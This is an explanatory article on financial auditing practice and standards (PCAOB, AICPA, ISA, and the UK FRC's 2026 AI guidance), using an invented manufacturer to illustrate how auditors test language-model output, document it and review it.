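# Language models in financial auditing: reliability rules, benchmark evidence and small local models

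## How an audit works and where language models are used in it

In a financial statement audit, an independent accounting firm gathers evidence about a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. The company's management prepares the accounts, which consist of a balance sheet, an income statement, a cash flow statement and explanatory notes. Investors and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. The opinion gives them reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence. Audit firms now use language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of this work, but the auditor remains responsible for the opinion.

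Internal auditors work for the company, check its controls and operations, and report to its management and board. They do not give the public an opinion on the accounts. Investment analysts start from the published accounts, mostly take the figures as correct, and estimate what the company is worth. The external auditor has to find out whether the figures are correct, and can obtain ledgers, invoices, contracts and bank statements that an analyst never sees. Many public tests of language models on financial documents use questions an analyst would ask, so a good score on them is only indirect evidence that a model can audit.

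### Planning: materiality and risk

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on audit work, divides an audit into planning, risk assessment, substantive fieldwork, concluding and reporting. Marlow Pumps, an invented example, is a listed manufacturer with revenue of $500 million and a pre-tax profit of $40 million. Its auditors begin by learning how the business earns its money, how its accounting systems work and where an error or fraud could enter the accounts. They treat sales recorded just before the year end as a high risk because the sales team earns bonuses on annual revenue, and they spend very little time on petty cash.

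Auditors also have to decide how large an error must be to matter. The Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants (HKICPA) sets out the test in *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2009), which conforms with the international standard, ISA 320. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors often start from a percentage of a headline figure. HKICPA's example for a manufacturer is 5% of pre-tax profit, which comes to $2 million for Marlow. The choice of base is a matter of judgment, and using 1% of revenue, HKICPA's example for a not-for-profit body, would raise the figure to $5 million.

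Undetected errors that are each well below $2 million can together exceed it. Four errors of $600,000 each, for example, total $2.4 million. Auditors therefore plan their tests around a lower figure, called performance materiality, which Marlow's auditors set at $1.5 million.

In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, accepted a 5% rule of thumb only as a first step. A smaller misstatement can still be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, keeps the company within the terms of a loan or raises management's pay. At Marlow, which earns $40 million, a $300,000 error could not hide a loss, but it could still be material if it kept the company from breaching a loan agreement or triggered a bonus for its managers.

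The $2 million materiality figure also helps show how serious a language model's mistakes are. Companies usually print their tables in thousands or millions of dollars and state the unit once, in the heading. Suppose a table in thousands shows a warranty provision of 3,200, or $3.2 million. A model that misreads the unit as millions will report $3.2 billion, an error about 1,600 times materiality. Most people would notice, since the provision would be six times Marlow's revenue. But the same mistake turns an entry of 3, or $3,000, into $3 million. That error of $2,997,000 is still above materiality, and $3 million looks ordinary for a company of this size. The mistake is in the auditor's evidence, not in Marlow's books, but it can lead the auditor to pursue a misstatement that does not exist or accept a figure that should have failed the test.

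Materiality sets the size of error that matters, and the audit risk model deals with the chance of missing one:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and its standard *AS 1101* defines four kinds of risk. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls will fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it.

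Suppose Marlow's auditors will accept an audit risk of 5% for revenue. They set inherent risk at its maximum, 100%, and judge that the company's controls would stop a material misstatement about half the time, so control risk is 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5), or 10%. If the auditors find that the controls don't work, control risk rises to 100%, the allowable detection risk falls to 5%, and they must test more.

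An appendix to *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, splits detection risk into two factors that are multiplied together. The first is the risk that analytical procedures, which compare related figures such as sales and tonnes shipped, miss a misstatement. The second is the risk that tests of individual items miss it. If Marlow's auditors think their comparisons would miss a material misstatement 30% of the time, the tests of individual items can carry a risk of 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%.

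These percentages are judgments, and the PCAOB warns that the formula leaves out some factors that affect risk. The formula also assumes a negligible risk that the auditor will choose the wrong procedure or fail to recognise an error in a document. This assumption matters a good deal when software reads the documents, because a language model that misreads invoices raises detection risk. The auditor cannot account for this in the formula without first measuring how often the language model makes mistakes.

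### Testing controls and figures

The 50% for control risk was an assumption, and the auditors need evidence for it. One control at Marlow blocks a sales invoice until the warehouse has recorded a shipment. To test this control, the auditors can ask staff about it, watch it work, inspect the records it produces or perform it again themselves. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* lists these methods in order from least to most evidence and does not accept asking alone as sufficient.

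Auditors have to decide how many shipments to check. In an example from the PCAOB, the auditor can tolerate a control that fails 5% of the time and finds no failures in 60 items. That may be enough to rely on the control, because if the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of drawing a sample with no failures would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. If the auditor finds two or more failures, they may conclude that the risk is too high.

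Auditors use substantive procedures to look for misstatements in the figures themselves. These procedures consist of analytical procedures and tests of details, which examine individual transactions and balances. Each test checks an assertion, a claim that management makes, explicitly or implicitly, in presenting the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* groups assertions into five categories. When Marlow reports $60 million owed by customers, it asserts that the debts exist, the list is complete, the amounts are right, Marlow holds the rights to the money, and the accounts classify and describe the debts properly.

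Vouching means checking a recorded amount against the documents that support it. An auditor might take a December sale from Marlow's ledger and look for the customer's order, the invoice, the shipping record and the payment on the bank statement. This tests whether the sale happened, but it cannot reveal a sale that Marlow never recorded, because the auditor started from the ledger. To test whether the ledger is complete, the auditor starts from shipping documents and looks for the matching ledger entries. Anyone who gives this job to a model has to specify where to start, because matching the same ledger entry and shipping document supports a different conclusion in each direction.

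Marlow issued 20,000 sales invoices in the year. The auditors can test all of them, select specific ones (such as every invoice above a certain amount or anything that looks odd), or draw a sample. Only a sample that represents the whole population allows them to estimate the error in the rest. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who tests 50 items, every twentieth from a population of 1,000, and finds overstatements of $3,000. Multiplying by twenty gives a projected overstatement of $60,000. If the auditor misreads an amount in the sample, that error is also multiplied by twenty.

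Any sample may differ from the population by chance, and the risk grows as the sample shrinks. Testing every item removes this risk. Auditors have long used software to run simple checks on whole ledgers, but people had to read invoices, contracts and delivery notes because these came as unstructured text and scans. A language model makes it affordable to read them all, which is a large part of its appeal to audit firms.

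The PCAOB points out that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement, either because the procedure was the wrong one or because the auditor failed to recognise the problem in the document. If a model misreads 1% of Marlow's 20,000 invoices, 200 results will be wrong and the auditors won't know which ones.

### Workpapers, review and the opinion

Auditors document each test in a workpaper, often a spreadsheet built on the firm's template, which records the procedures they performed, the evidence they examined and the conclusion they reached. Junior staff prepare most workpapers and a senior auditor reviews them. The engagement partner leads the audit and takes responsibility for it. Huang and colleagues describe reviewers as using judgment about what to examine instead of repeating every procedure, so a mistake in a cell that nobody checks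 can go unnoticed. Auditing standards set detailed requirements for evidence, supervision and record-keeping.

At the end, the auditors add up the misstatements. At Marlow they find $700,000 of revenue recorded in December for pumps that left the warehouse in January, and they project another $500,000 of overstatement from their samples. The total of $1.2 million is below materiality, but they still have to consider whether any of it matters for reasons other than size and allow for errors they did not find. Marlow corrects the December sales, and the partner signs an opinion without reservations. If the auditors had found a material misstatement and Marlow had refused to correct it, the partner would have had to say so in the opinion.

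### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing by having it predict the next word or word fragment and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Further training makes it better at following instructions and solving problems. The model builds an answer one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An answer can also be fluent but false, and information that a model makes up is usually called a hallucination.

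Frontier models are the most capable language models available at a given time, and customers usually access them over the internet through the developer. A small model has roughly ten billion parameters or fewer and fits on one workstation or server. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download and run. Some open-weight models are small, but many are far too large for one workstation. Huang and colleagues tested several models, listing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 as open and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as closed. An audit firm can run an open-weight model on hardware it controls, which keeps client data inside the firm.

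Retrieval means searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and giving them to the model along with the question. If Marlow's auditors want to know whether a 90-page lease allows an early exit, search software picks out the likely clauses and the model answers from those. If the search misses the right clause, the model has to answer without it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, such as several thousand invoices with the correct date, amount and customer marked on each. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, whereas retrieval changes only the text the model receives.

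An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out several steps toward a goal, using tools. Huang and colleagues gave each agent a blank workpaper and a folder of client records, bank confirmations and planning documents. Its only tool was a command line, which it could use to open files, run calculations and edit spreadsheets. The agent decided which files to open and in what order, and could call the model up to 200 times.

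### The audit tasks that models are given

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), based mainly on conversations with larger audit firms, reported that these firms used generative AI mostly for administration and research. They used it to write first drafts of memos and presentations and to search internal accounting and auditing guidance. Some firms did not allow it in audit procedures, citing data privacy and unreliable output. Most were investing in further uses, including summarising legal documents and comparing amounts in the financial statements with audited amounts. Since then, people have tried a much wider range of tasks. Huang and colleagues gave agents whole workpapers to complete on cash, debt, payables, receivables, fixed assets, revenue and journal entries, and KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has tried agents on a full company audit.

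The tasks differ in how closely they resemble answering a question about a filing, which is what the best-known financial benchmarks measure.

| Task | Example at Marlow Pumps | Resemblance to a question about a filing |
|---|---|---|
| Searching standards and guidance | How to account for a pump sold with a five-year service contract | Partial: the answer is in a text, but applying it takes judgment |
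| Reading contracts and minutes | Whether a loan agreement sets a minimum profit | Close: the answer is in a supplied document |
| Extracting and recalculating figures | Recomputing the year's depreciation from the asset list | Very close: find the numbers, then calculate |
| Matching documents | Agreeing an invoice to the order, the shipping record and the bank receipt | Slight: several records, which may conflict |
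| Drafting workpapers | Completing the receivables workpaper | Slight: choosing evidence, doing the tests and reaching a conclusion |

A model that can find revenue in an annual report and compute its growth has shown some of the skill needed for recalculation. It has shown much less of the skill needed for matching, where the reported figure is in doubt and must be checked against other documents, some written by the client and some by outsiders such as a bank. Questions about filings also tend to have an answer in the filing, but an auditor vouching Marlow's December sales may find no shipping record. The auditor should then record in the workpaper that they could not complete the test, and ask Marlow for the missing record.

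## What auditing standards require of evidence, review and records

Auditing standards do not forbid language models, but their requirements still apply in full when a model does the work. Which standards apply depends on the company. PCAOB standards govern audits of companies listed in the United States, such as Marlow Pumps. Auditors of most private American companies follow the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) or national versions of them.

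| Standard | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB AS 1105 and AS 2301, as amended in 2024 | Evidence and testing | Financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
| PCAOB AS 1201, as amended in 2024 | Supervision | Financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 |
| PCAOB AS 1215 | Documentation | 2004, with later amendments |
| PCAOB QC 1000 | The firm's quality control | 15 December 2026 |
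| AICPA AU-C 500, as revised by SAS 142 | Evidence | Periods ending on or after 15 December 2022 |
| AICPA SAS 146 | Quality management on one audit | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
| AICPA SQMS 1 | The firm's quality management | 15 December 2025 |
| ISA 500 | Evidence | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2009 |
| ISQM 1 | The firm's quality management | 15 December 2022 |

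If Marlow's financial year is the calendar year, its 2026 audit is the first under the PCAOB's amended rules on evidence and testing.

### What counts as evidence

Suppose Marlow recorded 5,000 purchases in the year, worth $200 million. Its auditors want to know whether the purchases took place and whether the amounts are right. Marlow gives them an export of its purchase ledger and its suppliers' invoices as PDFs. For each ledger entry, a language model looks for the invoice and compares the supplier, date and amount. It reports 4,850 matches and flags the other 150 entries.

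The PCAOB defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion, whether it comes from audit procedures or elsewhere. This can include the model's list of matches, but the list's reliability depends on the underlying documents and on how accurately the model read them. The model's explanation of why it matched an invoice, however convincing, adds no evidence that the goods arrived.

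Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If a manager at Marlow forged invoices from a supplier that does not exist, the model could match every one of them, so testing all 5,000 entries would not help. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable, so the auditors might ask some suppliers directly what they billed.

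The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must change or add tests if there are signs that a document may not be authentic. A person might notice that one supplier's invoice numbers run in an unbroken sequence, as if Marlow were its only customer, while a model told to compare three fields may not mention it.

The auditors might also use the matching to test a control, such as a manager's approval of each invoice before payment. The amended standard allows one procedure to have two purposes, but the auditor has to achieve both. An invoice can agree with the ledger even though nobody approved it, so the model would also have to find the approval records.

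### Testing the source files

Because Marlow produced the ledger export itself, the auditors must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test Marlow's controls over it. They must also consider whether it is detailed enough for their purpose. For example, they can add up the export and compare the total with the $200 million in the accounts, which would reveal a missing month.

The invoices came from suppliers but reached the auditors through Marlow, which could have altered them. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, added in 2024, requires the auditors to understand where the files came from and how Marlow received, stored and processed them. They must then test whether Marlow changed the files, or test its controls over them. For example, they could obtain copies of some invoices from the suppliers and compare them with the PDFs. If Marlow supplied only data that its software had extracted from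 the invoices, the auditors would also need to understand how the software extracted it.

Firms found the paragraph hard to apply. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025), which represents US audit firms, told the regulator in July 2025 that its members still had unanswered questions and that some doubted they could comply. The PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement that September. Under its main test, which McGowan (2025) quotes in the CAQ newsletter *Audit Insider*, auditors need no separate testing if there is no more than a "remote possibility" that the company modified the information. Invoices that go straight from suppliers into a locked archive might pass, but those kept in a shared folder where Marlow's accounts staff can edit files probably would not. In October 2025, the PCAOB's staff published worked examples in *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information*,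 which is staff guidance and does not have the force of a rule.

These checks establish whether the files are reliable. The auditors still need to know that all 5,000 entries reached the model and that it read the invoices correctly.

### Flagged entries and reported matches

Before the 2024 amendments, the PCAOB had detailed rules for evaluating a sample but none for the items an auditor picks out while testing a whole population, according to the adopting release, PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024). The PCAOB states there that the amendments do not address matters specific to artificial intelligence. However, a model that matches invoices fits the release's definition of a tool as specialised software that examines, sorts, filters and analyses transactions, or otherwise generates information that aids the auditor's judgment.

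Under the amended AS 2301, the auditors must investigate the flagged entries and determine whether, alone or together, they indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. Suppose the model misread the invoices for 100 of the 150 entries because the scans were poor. The auditors can read those invoices themselves and clear the entries. Another 20 entries differ from the invoice amount, and the auditors add the confirmed differences to their list of misstatements. The last 30 have no invoice. Marlow's explanation is not enough on its own, so the auditors look for other support, such as a delivery record and a payment. If all 30 came from the same factory, a control there may have failed.

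The 4,850 reported matches are a bigger problem, because nothing prompts anyone to look at them. No PCAOB, AICPA or international standard sets a numerical accuracy threshold for tools, so the auditors have to decide how much error they can accept.

A single threshold would be hard to set. If 1% of the matches are wrong, about 48 ledger entries lack the support the auditors think they have. At an average of $40,000 each, these entries total about $1.9 million, above Marlow's performance materiality of $1.5 million. Most of the purchases may be genuine, but the auditors have no good evidence for them. At the same error rate, unsupported staff expense claims averaging $200 would total less than $10,000.

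The auditors could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of matches by hand. As in the test of the shipping control, finding no errors in 60 matches would suggest a rate below 5%, while finding none in about 300 would suggest a rate below 1%. The standards do not prescribe either sample size.

### Review by the engagement team and the firm

AS 1201 makes the engagement partner responsible for supervising the audit, with help from other team members. Reviewers must evaluate whether the team did the work and documented it, whether the procedures met their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. They supervise more closely when the risk is higher or the person doing the work is less experienced.

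The standard is written for supervising people. At Marlow, the sensible reading is that the junior auditor who ran the model is responsible for the matching and a more senior auditor reviews it. A second model could check the first one's matches but could not replace the reviewer, because the PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires a record of the person or persons who reviewed the work.

A reviewer may look at a tidy spreadsheet of 4,850 matches and sign it off. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a long list of correct results probably makes it worse. To review the matching properly, the senior auditor would have to open some of the invoices, including ones the model did not flag.

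Most engagement teams cannot test a language model thoroughly themselves, so firms run a certification process to establish that a tool works as intended for a stated use. A certification for typed English invoices would give Marlow's auditors little evidence of how well the tool reads handwritten delivery notes in German. For PCAOB audits, certification falls under QC 1000, which requires a firm to set objectives for the quality of its audits, identify what could prevent it from meeting them, and respond to those risks. These requirements cover the technology that teams use. The firm also has to protect client data, which limits where it can run the model.

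The PCAOB (2026) amended QC 1000 in September, and Bramwell (2026) reports that the SEC has approved the amendments. Under one of them, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit has to consider whether similar deficiencies exist in others only if the problem led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. This matters for shared software because one fault can affect many audits. If a firm's model treats suppliers' credit notes as invoices, it could repeat the mistake in every audit that uses the tool, whereas a junior auditor who made the same mistake would affect only a few. If the mistake could leave any of those audits without enough evidence, the firm has to look at the others.

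Another amendment lets firms consider compensating measures when judging whether their quality control is deficient. A firm could argue, for example, that its teams' manual checks would have caught the credit notes, but the strength of that argument depends on the records of those checks.

### What another auditor must be able to reconstruct

AS 1215 requires a workpaper to be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of the procedures, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

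The record therefore has to make the work understandable, but it does not have to let someone rerun the model and get the same output. Reproducing the output would be difficult with many hosted models because their answers can vary from run to run. The developer may also withdraw a version within a few years, while auditors must keep their documentation for seven.

The auditors therefore need to save the original output. "The model matched 4,850 of 5,000 entries" would not be enough for an outsider to understand the test. A usable record would contain:

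- the ledger export, its total and the source of the invoices
- the model's name and version, its instructions, and the differences it was told to ignore
- the result for each entry, with the name of the matching invoice file
- how the team resolved each of the 150 flagged entries
- which matches people checked by hand, and what they found
- who ran the model, who reviewed the work, and the dates

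It is hard to explain the nature of the procedure without giving the instructions and model version, although AS 1215 does not mention them. Auditors must identify the items they inspected, but the standard does not require them to keep copies of all 5,000 invoices. If they test every item above a set amount, they can identify the items by describing the population and the scope of the test. For significant contracts, they must keep a copy or an abstract.

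If the team forgets to save the output and an inspector asks for it two years later, the auditors would have to show that they did enough work at the time, and a spoken explanation is not sufficient by itself. Running the model again might show that the invoices agree with the ledger, but not that anyone compared them before the partner signed the opinion.

The auditors also have to keep information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter. If the first run raises serious doubts about a supplier and a second run with different instructions does not, they cannot keep only the second. The SEC's own retention rules cover electronic records and correspondence from the audit, and could extend to an auditor's exchanges with a chatbot.

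The audit team must finish its procedures and supervisory reviews before it releases the report, and then has 14 days to assemble the final file. This deadline applies to the largest firms for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and to other firms from a year later. After the deadline, auditors can add to the file if they record the date, a name and the reason, but they cannot delete anything.

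The amended QC 1000 cut the retention period for quality-control documents from seven years to five. A firm that files its certification tests with these documents could discard the tests two years before the workpapers that relied on them.

### Private companies and other countries

Much of this would be the same if Marlow were a private company. Before the AICPA revised its evidence standard, AU-C 500, it described the standard as substantially the same as ISA 500. The revised version directs auditors to consider whether information is accurate, complete, authentic and open to bias. Paragraph .10A has no exact equivalent in ISA 500, which instead requires auditors to consider the relevance and reliability of the information they use, including information from outside the company. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, proposed a revised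 ISA 500 in 2022, so auditors need to check which version applies to the year they are auditing.

ISQM 1 and its American counterpart, SQMS 1, require firms to obtain, maintain and use suitable technology. For individual audits, the AICPA's SAS 146 corresponds to the international ISA 220, whose guidance lists automation bias among the biases that can affect an auditor's judgment. The AICPA and international rules on documentation also require records that would let an experienced auditor who was not involved understand the work. They generally allow 60 days to assemble the file, compared with the PCAOB's 14.

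### What US bodies have said about AI

The PCAOB has traditionally tried to keep its standards neutral on technology, according to *AI and the Pursuit of Audit Quality*, a speech on its website. The speech also proposes risk-management guidance on AI and an "Innovation Lab" where the regulator, audit firms and technologists would experiment together. The staff's July 2024 Spotlight, the outreach update that found firms using generative AI mostly for administration and research, set no new requirements and is now mainly useful as a record of early practice.

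Pressure for something more specific grew in 2026, after the PCAOB's leadership changed in February. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) describes dozens of letters from auditors, investors, lawmakers and others, many of which put AI among the top threats. In June the PCAOB asked for comments on which standards to work on next, with data and technology among the possible projects. It lists 35 replies.

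The four largest firms all want the PCAOB to pay attention to AI, judging by the extracts in *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in*, an article on the accounting news site Going Concern. PwC called AI the board's "foremost priority" and asked for guidance and a task force. KPMG wanted staff guidance on applying the existing standards to AI and automated procedures. Deloitte thought the standards largely work for AI "at the conceptual level", but that some areas may need guidance or specific amendments. EY, the most cautious, opposed broad or prescriptive new standards for now and preferred that the board explain how existing principles apply.

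The disagreement is fairly narrow, since none of the four asks in these extracts for detailed binding rules on AI straight away. The firms have an interest in favoring guidance, which can make inspections more predictable and usually costs them less than a new standard. But their argument that technology changes too quickly for detailed rules is reasonable. A rule written for software that extracts invoice totals might not suit an agent that chooses its own tests.

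The experience with paragraph .10A suggests that principles alone are not always enough. The paragraph is short and technology-neutral, yet a year after its adoption some firms were unsure whether they could comply. The PCAOB responded with a policy statement and worked examples, and left the paragraph unchanged. Similar examples for language models could show how many matches a team might check, or what a reviewer should open.

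The AICPA also favoured staff guidance in its letter to the PCAOB. The AICPA published questions and answers on AI in October 2025 and a practice aid in October 2026, neither of which changes its standards. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the board is considering whether auditors need guidance on generative AI and agents. The UK's audit regulator issued guidance on both topics in 2026.

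By November 2026 the PCAOB had decided to write staff guidance on how companies use "super intelligence (SI)" in financial reporting and how auditors use it in their work, according to its agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. The agenda does not define the term, but lists it with data analytics and automation as something companies and auditors increasingly use, so it appears to mean AI. Data and technology remains a research project, and the agenda has no project for a separate AI standard.

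## The UK regulator's 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, has published more detailed advice on language models than its American counterpart. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (30 March 2026) describes how a model can harm an audit and how a firm can guard against this. In a press release, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC called it the first such guidance from any audit regulator and said that no failings in audits had prompted it.

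The guidance is non-prescriptive, as the law firm RPC notes in *The risks and rewards of AI*. If Marlow Pumps were a British company, its auditors would still have to meet the UK versions of the ISAs and ISQM 1, but could choose safeguards other than those the FRC describes. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, a working group with members from eight audit firms helped develop the text. The guidance is mainly for the central teams that build a firm's tools and write its audit methods.

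The guidance covers only risks to the quality of audits in which a firm uses an AI tool. The FRC mentions cyber-attacks on client data in cloud services, the cost of the technology and the gradual loss of human expertise, but leaves them out of scope. A firm choosing between a hosted model and one on its own hardware will therefore find help on accuracy but very little on confidentiality.

*FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) summarises separate guidance on independence from November 2026. If Marlow's auditors regularly passed on AI-generated ideas about its marketing, an outsider might think they had become too close to management. Reporting a control weakness does not raise this concern when the standards require auditors to report it.

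### Three risks to audit quality

The FRC groups the risks into deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology. Deficient output is wrong, incomplete or otherwise unfit for its purpose, and the FRC lists five kinds.

| Kind of deficiency | What the model does | Example at Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Makes up information | A workpaper cites a delivery note that does not exist |
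| Omission | Leaves out something that belongs in the output | A summary of a loan agreement leaves out the minimum profit Marlow must earn |
| Distortion | Changes the meaning or emphasis | The board discussed closing a factory, and the summary reports a decision to close it |
| Faulty reasoning | Draws a conclusion that does not follow | The model counts a sale in December because of the invoice date, although the pumps left in January |
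| Inconsistency | Contradicts itself or an earlier output without good reason | A lease lasts five years on one page of the output and seven on another |

Omissions are probably the hardest of these to catch. A reviewer can look up a cited delivery note and find that it does not exist, but nothing in a summary shows that a loan condition is missing.

The FRC attributes these deficiencies to limits on what models can learn and how much text they can consider at once, their dependence on training data, and a lack of true understanding. Whether models understand anything is disputed, but a firm can test a model without settling that question. People also cause deficient output by giving a model poor material or vague instructions. If an auditor asks only for a summary of a long contract, the model may shorten every part equally, including the few clauses that matter to the audit.

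An auditor can also misuse a sound output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool checks whether contracts contain leases and summarises the relevant passages. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract, so does not look for other obligations that the company may need to record.

A non-compliant methodology is one that falls short of auditing standards even when the tool works and staff follow their instructions. For example, a firm might replace a careful manual test of 60 invoices with a quick AI check of all 20,000, which may give weaker evidence about each invoice. The FRC does not require the new procedure to be as persuasive as the old one, provided the firm does not overstate the evidence it provides and the audit as a whole meets the standards.

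### How errors grow when components are combined

Most audit tools contain more than a language model. A matching tool, for example, might use one program to turn scans into text, a model to find the amounts and another program to compare them with the ledger. The FRC describes three ways such a combination can fail.

A small error in one component can grow in later steps, which the FRC calls amplification. If the scanning program misses a decimal point in a unit price, a later step may multiply the wrong price by 500 pumps. Information can also become distorted as it passes through several steps, even if each works properly. A condition such as "if the customer accepts delivery" might appear in the first summary of a contract but disappear when the system summarises that summary. Components can also misinterpret each other's output. If one writes 3 December as 3/12 and the next reads dates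 in the American format, it will record the sale as 12 March.

Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent performs 20 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it will finish correctly about 67% of the time (0.98^20), assuming that errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result. The real figure could be higher if later steps catch earlier mistakes. The FRC therefore suggests putting checks at several points in the process and removing unnecessary steps.

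Agents have a further problem because the model may plan the work as well as do it. As the record of a task gets longer, the system may have to condense it, which can change the goal. For example, "check that every December sale shipped by 31 December" could become "check that every December sale has a shipping record", and Marlow's late shipments would then pass the check.

### Designing the tool

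The FRC's safeguards fall into four groups: system design and development, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. To some extent, firms can rely more on one safeguard and less on another. For example, good test results may justify less review, while a tool that lets auditors write their own prompts may need more, because the firm cannot test those prompts in advance.

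At the design stage, the FRC suggests dividing a difficult task into smaller ones and giving the model a separate prompt for each. A second model can check the first one's work, and ordinary software can reject an answer that has no citation or a total that does not equal its parts. Firms should also control updates to the model. The FRC is cautious about fine-tuning, which can make a model worse at other tasks and undermine reliance on the developer's tests, and it often prefers better prompts or tools. It also accepts that cheaper, lighter models may do as well as more expensive ones on many tasks.

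The FRC prefers that the model write code, or some other structured request, and leave calculations to a computational tool, because language models are often not naturally strong at computation. There is a good case for code even if a model usually gets its sums right, because the same code gives the same answer each time and a reviewer can read the formula.

Code does not protect against a wrong input. If Marlow spreads the $800,000 cost of a machine evenly over eight years, the annual depreciation is $100,000. If a model instead takes a ten-year life from an outdated policy, the code will divide correctly but return $80,000.

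### Certification, step by step

Because certification covers a tool in a particular use, the firm has to decide how broadly to define each use. A broad definition means fewer certifications, but more testing for each. If two uses are similar, such as summarising board minutes and summarising leases, the firm may be able to reuse some of the work.

The FRC describes the process in three parts:

1. The firm evaluates the inputs, which are the training data, the prompts and any documents the tool consults. Developers usually do not share their training data. The FRC does not treat this as a reason to reject a model, but it may call for more testing.
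2. The firm evaluates the architecture, meaning how the components fit together, and the logic of each component where it can see it. For components from outside suppliers, it may be able to obtain independent assurance.
3. The firm tests the outputs on ordinary cases, edge cases, a diverse range of cases, and cases aimed at known weaknesses.

For a tool that matches Marlow's invoices, an ordinary case would be a typed invoice for one delivery, and an edge case might be an invoice for three deliveries. The diverse cases could include invoices in different languages and layouts. To test for hallucination, the firm could remove a shipping record and check whether the model reports the record as missing or invents one.

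The firm decides, without a fixed pass mark, how many deficiencies it can tolerate and how serious they can be, depending on what auditors will use the output for and how closely they will check it. Before full certification, the firm can release the tool to a few teams. These teams often carry out the full conventional procedure at the same time, as in KPMG's parallel run of AI agents.

Once the tool is in use, the firm monitors the quality of its output and looks for patterns in the tool's failures. The firm may need to certify the tool again if an update materially changes its performance, auditors want to use it for something materially different, problems appear, or the relevant standards or policies change. The firm can also set a time limit on the certification.

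These last stages were weak when the regulator examined the six largest UK firms, mostly in 2024. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that all six had a certification process, but none formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. Firms mainly monitored how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing. They generally relied on the person in charge of a tool to notice when it needed recertification, and only one firm required recertification at least every three years. The firms were still planning how to adapt their processes to AI.

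The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures, although FRC inspectors saw only limited use in the past year's audits. The subject moves quickly, so these inspections may be some way behind practice. ICAEW's *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026) reports that EY had rolled out agents across its global audit operations by September. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI. In December it also published a general paper on designing monitoring procedures, which Umesh (2026) describes in *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems*.

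### Training and human review

Certification covers how a tool performs when people use it as intended, so staff need to know what the intended use is. The FRC suggests training staff on when to use the tool, how to write prompts and which mistakes to expect. A firm can also limit them to a library of prompts that specialists have written and tested. This makes the results more predictable but the tool less flexible.

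The FRC distinguishes review, in which a person checks the finished output, from oversight, in which a person steps in while an agent is working. For example, a firm might require an auditor's approval before an agent emails one of Marlow's suppliers, which is only useful if the auditor understands the task well enough to know when to refuse.

Reviewers also have to resist automation bias, and the FRC tells firms to warn them about it. A warning alone is probably a weak safeguard, because a person can know about the bias and still skim a well-written answer. A more practical suggestion is for reviewers to form their own view and compare it with the output. If Marlow's audit manager listed the main revenue risks before opening the model's list, the manager would be more likely to notice that the model had left out the sales team's bonuses.

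### The board-minutes example

The FRC describes two hypothetical tools in detail. The first summarises a company's board minutes, which auditors read for signs of risk.

The tool divides the minutes into segments and gives each a fixed identifier. The model then summarises each meeting separately. With a second prompt, it looks across all the meetings for themes that would not be visible in any one of them. At Marlow, three passing mentions of late payment by the same customer might together suggest that the customer cannot pay. A third prompt combines the results into one summary.

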